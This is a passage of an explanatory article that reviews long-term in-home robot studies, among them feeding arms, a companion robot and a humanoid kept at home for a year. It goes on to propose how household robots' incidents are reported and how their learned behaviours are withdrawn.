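Few studies have kept robots in homes long enough to provide evidence on this scale, and most of them involve people who need help with daily life. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a 39-year-old man controlled a wheeled robot with signals from his forearm muscles. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) and *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested robot arms that feed people.

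For *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026) left a small talking robot with women aged 85 to 90 who had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Emily Kate Genatowski, a historian in Vienna, by contrast, chose to live with a general-purpose humanoid as research. In her TED talk, *My Year Living with a Robot*, she says she spent "the greater part of this past year" with a Unitree G1, the model used in the HomeBody demonstration.

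| Study | Homes | Length | Problems | Did it test learning preferences from choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 12 days | The software mistook a cup for its lid. | No. Researchers chose control gestures that suited the user. |
| Nanavati and colleagues | 1 | 5 days, 10 meals | Conditions in the home interfered with normal operation. | No. The user selected each bite. |
| Jenamani and colleagues | 2 | 5 days, 6 meals | Researchers had to intervene a few times. | No. Users stated their preferences. |
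| Nagata and colleagues | 5 | 18 months | Replies were slow, repetitive or off the topic. | No. |
| Genatowski | 1 | Most of a year | The robot broke cups, vases and wine glasses. | No. It did not recognise her. |

In the 12-day study, a researcher stayed nearby in case the robot had to be stopped. The user performed 11 tasks, which took between two and thirteen minutes each. When he steered without automatic help, the time he took to fetch a cup and drink from it fell by about 33 seconds a day. He also learned to put objects where the camera could see them, and to ask for a "cup with lid" instead of a "cup". The robot's automatic help then worked better, partly because he had adapted to it. Testers should therefore record how people adapt to the robot, or they may mistake the household's adaptation for an improvement in the robot.

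Nanavati and colleagues worked with a man who could not eat without help to list what might go wrong during a meal. The user may cough, join a conversation or no longer want the bite. Food may fall off the fork, or the network may fail. The man pointed out that users could recover from many of these problems if they could pause the robot, redirect it or make it try again. According to ICT&Health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently*, the robot was about 80% accurate in an earlier study outside the home. Using it in the home added problems that are easy to overlook, such as poor lighting and the risk that a heavy robot could tip over a table.

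The 18-month study shows why a good satisfaction score is weak evidence that a robot understands people. The women's usability ratings ranged from 62.5 to 95 out of 100, and four of the five wanted to keep the robot, yet their most common complaint in interviews was the quality of the robot's conversation. When the robot answered badly or fell silent, one woman sometimes blamed an imaginary animal that she believed was persecuting her. A household robot's unexplained mistakes could also become part of a resident's delusions. About eight months into the stay, the researchers replaced the robots with a commercial version and lost access to the interaction logs, so they could not count the errors in the remaining ten months.

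Genatowski's robot could detect obstacles, but it also gestured as it talked. It broke cups, vases and all of her wine glasses, according to Alvy's (2026) summary of the talk, *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*. Her insurance company thought her request to cover the robot was a joke. According to The Recursive's *Who Pays When the Robot Breaks a Window?*, the robot does not recognise even the person it lives with, because this avoids storing biometric data, so it could hardly have learned her preferences separately from her guests'. Her year with the robot is useful evidence about breakages, insurance and other people's reactions, which were closer to the purpose of her project than preference learning was.

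Other research was less like ordinary home life than it sounds. In *Living with a robot at home*, Hung, Case and colleagues (2026) discuss a delivery robot that 33 people saw only in demonstrations, and video-call robots that stayed in five Canadian care homes. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites long field tests of a wheeled robot that carried things through doors and between floors in a care facility and an office building. The robot succeeded in 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80% of 40 at the other. It failed 17 of 119 runs in total, which is far from 54,750 clean trials, although a failed delivery is not necessarily harmful.

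Some researchers have tested or plan to test how well people can teach a robot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns from what people with paralysis say about things like the robot's speed and distance. The test used a simulated meal task in which a human operator controlled the arm. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to have care providers teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a realistic model home. They point out that most earlier tests of this kind took place in laboratories with a robotics expert present.

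None of these studies tested whether a robot could infer a household's preferences from observed choices over weeks or months. The closest long-term evidence comes from the Nest thermostat. A proper home trial would have to continue after the novelty wears off and run with little help from researchers. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) lists both among the demands of long deployments. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends planning from the start to log faults, such as missed charging docks and dropped connections, and how long the robot takes to recover. A trial of preference learning should also log each inference and what the family thought of it.

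### Reporting incidents

Genatowski founded a company that uses sensor readings and maintenance logs to divide responsibility for an accident among the owner, manufacturer, software developer and network provider, according to The Recursive. Preventing the next accident takes more information. If the robot carries Luis's stick to the hall, its report should state:

- **Action:** It moved the stick from the chair to the hall stand at 8.05.
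- **Inferred preference:** The household likes the stick kept in the hall.
- **Evidence:** Ana moved it there three times, and the robot did not see who brought it back.
- **Situation:** Luis was sitting on the chair.
- **Discovery:** He reached for the stick at 8.20 and found it missing.
- **Result:** Ana caught his arm, and nobody was hurt.

The last line of the report describes a near miss, which the maker should investigate as seriously as a fall, since only luck prevented one. The report also shows that the robot's mistake was to ignore that someone kept returning the stick to the chair. An engineer who read only that the robot had moved a stick might improve the robot's grip or route instead.

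Everyone in the home should be able to report an incident by speaking to the robot, without going through the person who has the app. The robot should also log every time someone stops it or reverses what it did, because many people will correct a mistake without reporting it. These reports contain details of family life, so the maker should receive the written record first and ask for video only if the video is needed and the people shown agree.

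### Withdrawing a learned behaviour

The builder should decide before release what will make the robot give up a behaviour, because a company with thousands of robots in homes has a strong incentive to call an accident a one-off.

| What happens | What the robot stops doing | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is hurt or narrowly escapes injury | That behaviour, and others based on the same kind of inference | Every home with the same software |
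| Actions rated 95% certain are wrong far more than one time in twenty | Acting on such inferences without asking | Every home with the same software |
| A resident reverses the same action twice in a week | That behaviour, until it has asked why | That home |
| The evidence proves faulty, as with the full cupboard | Everything it inferred from that evidence | That home |
| A resident's health or abilities change | Behaviours that affect that person, until someone has checked them | That home |

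An emergency stop has to work faster than any of this. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a four-legged robot with an arm in the home of a wheelchair user, who steered the robot with his mouth. Pressing a button with his chin cancelled whatever the robot was doing, and pressing it again gave him back control.

Withdrawing a behaviour means returning to a safe default, which may require the robot to do more. If it has learned to leave Luis's pill in the cupboard, it must start bringing the pill again. If it stops hanging the white mug on the low hook, as it has learned to do, the mug could end up on a shelf he can't reach. The robot should tell him what will change and make sure he can manage. Even small changes can be upsetting. One woman in the 18-month study was confused when her replacement robot, which looked identical, restarted its count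 of the days since they had met.

The maker should restore a behaviour involved in an accident only after it has found the cause, corrected it and repeated the relevant tests. If the correction changes how the robot makes inferences, the maker can no longer rely on trials the robot passed before the accident.
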